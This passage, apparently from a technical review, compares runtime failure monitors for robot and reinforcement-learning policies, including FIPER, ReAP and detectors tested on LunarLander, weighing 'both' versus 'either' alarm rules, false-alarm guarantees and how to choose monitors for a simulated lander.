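Tests on robots that handle objects provide more evidence. Unlike in the RL benchmarks, most of these robots learned by copying demonstrations, and the monitors had to predict whether a task would fail. If a robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions, an alarm therefore counts as false even though the conditions have changed.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines a score for unfamiliar camera observations with a score for uncertainty about the next actions. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Its chance of a false alarm therefore cannot be higher than that of either score used alone with the same threshold.

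Liu and colleagues chose the opposite rule for their monitor, ReAP, in which either of two parts can raise the alarm. One part judges the current camera image, and the other predicts the result of the robot's proposed actions and judges that. The proposed actions matter to the second part, whose balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task.

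Both groups tested both rules. The table gives FIPER's averages over five tasks and ReAP's results from one test with each of two robot policies, OpenVLA and π₀.

| Monitor | Rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Both | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER | Either | 100% | 95% |
| ReAP, OpenVLA | Both | 55% | 8% |
| ReAP, OpenVLA | Either | 83% | 28% |
| ReAP, π₀ | Both | 63% | 1% |
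| ReAP, π₀ | Either | 85% | 3% |

The best rule depends on which errors the parts make. FIPER's parts raised so many false alarms at these thresholds that requiring them to agree was the only usable option. ReAP's parts more often missed failures, so accepting an alarm from either one helped.

FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the action score alone and 0.67 for the observation score alone. Nearly all of the gain over the action score came from two real-robot tasks. On the three simulated tasks, the combination was at most 0.01 better. FIPER also raised its alarms later, after 30% of the run compared with 25% for the action score. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across their test tasks, so all of these figures may somewhat overstate performance.

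FIPER's guarantee limits false alarms over a whole run, with targets from 1% to 10%. It does not cover the thresholds behind the 35% in the table. With the two threshold types it does cover, FIPER still raised false alarms on 13% and 16% of successful runs. The tests included successful runs in changed conditions, where the guarantee does not apply. On the real robots, Römer and colleagues also had only ten successful runs for calibration, too few to guarantee a limit below 1 in 11.

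ReAP's "either" rule caught only four more failures than the better of its two parts on each robot policy. On OpenVLA, the action-based part alone caught 58 of 75 failures with 13 false alarms. Adding the image-based part brought this to 62 failures and 21 false alarms, a doubtful gain because it added twice as many false alarms as detections. On π₀, the image-based part alone caught 47 of 60 failures with two false alarms. The combination caught 51 with three, so adding the second part was worthwhile there.

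Liu and colleagues prefer "either" because it scored highest in all four of their simulated settings on a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms. Such a measure can also give credit for alarms that go off before anything has gone wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 29% to 38% of one monitor's alarms on two sets of tasks came before the failure began, compared with 7% to 21% for a monitor that fused several signals. Some of these may have been early warnings, but others were probably false alarms on runs that happened to fail later.

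### Choosing monitors for a lander

Suppose an operator of the simulated lander expects four faults: bad sensor readings, a stuck engine, changed dynamics and late readings. An alarm has to come within 50 steps, and false alarms may interrupt at most one flight in 20. The delays below come from Mittag and colleagues' test of eight detectors on LunarLander.

| Likely fault | Monitor | Average delay | Response |
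|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy or missing readings | Time-series features | Under 1 step | Fallback controller with backup sensors |
| Changed dynamics | Time-series features | 27 steps | Fallback controller with backup sensors |
| Stuck engine | Mahalanobis distance | 32 steps | Fallback controller |
| Late readings | None fast enough | – | Check time stamps before and during flight |

Kernel density ranked stuck-engine flights slightly better than Mahalanobis distance but took 45 steps to raise an alarm, which leaves little margin. For late readings, the fastest alarm took 73 steps and came from a score barely better than chance. Comparing each reading's time stamp with the clock would be faster and would need no model.

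The operator therefore needs two monitors. If each uses its highest score in 39 clean flights as the threshold, each has at most a 1 in 40 chance of a false alarm on the next flight, provided the flights are exchangeable. The chance that either raises a false alarm then stays within the limit of 1 in 20. These thresholds are stricter than those used to measure the delays in the table, and a similar rule made PEDM's alarms so slow. The operator would have to inject the faults again and measure the new delays. If the stuck engine then took more than 50 steps to detect, ACTI-Forward would be worth trying. Its alarms took about nine steps on average across six environments, though at a threshold that 5% of clean steps exceeded.

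The right response depends partly on how often an alarm is real. If one flight in 200 develops a fault, and the monitors catch 90% of faults but also raise an alarm on 1 in 20 fault-free flights, only about 8% of alarms are real. Abandoning the flight at every alarm would mostly end flights that had no fault. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms cause needless shutdowns and can teach operators to ignore the monitor. A false alarm does much less harm if it triggers a fallback controller that lands safely but less efficiently.

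Stopping is a safe response for a slow warehouse robot but not for a lander in mid-air, which would fall. If the controller runs 50 times a second, the operator's limit of 50 steps lasts one second, which is too short for a person to understand the problem and take over. An additional, lower threshold could mark the flight for inspection after landing without interrupting it.

The alarm also does not identify its cause. Time-series features react to bad readings and to changed dynamics, so the response has to be safe in both cases. To narrow down the cause, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) trains one predictive model on successful runs and another on known failures, sets a threshold for each by conformal prediction, and combines the two to separate known failures from anomalies. An operator could then prepare a specific recovery for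 each known failure and send the anomalies to a person.

### What the parts cannot detect

A combination of monitors can detect only the changes that at least one of them can detect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* pairs a monitor for erratic actions with a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress. The paper acknowledges that the robot may fail in other ways, and that raising an alarm when either monitor is triggered may add false alarms.

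On LunarLander, most detectors that did not use the agent's actions performed close to chance on delayed observations. Combining them would add computing time and increase the risk of a false alarm, but would probably add almost no ability to detect the delay.

Monitors fitted to the same clean flights also have the same gaps in their data. If every clean flight started above the pad, a harmless start further to one side could set off several monitors at once. The operator might take their agreement as strong evidence of a fault, even though they all went off because the clean flights included no starts like that one.

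Monitors that together cover every channel can still miss a fault if each reads only its own channel. For example, a state monitor and a reward monitor running side by side would both miss the moved reward on the ring.
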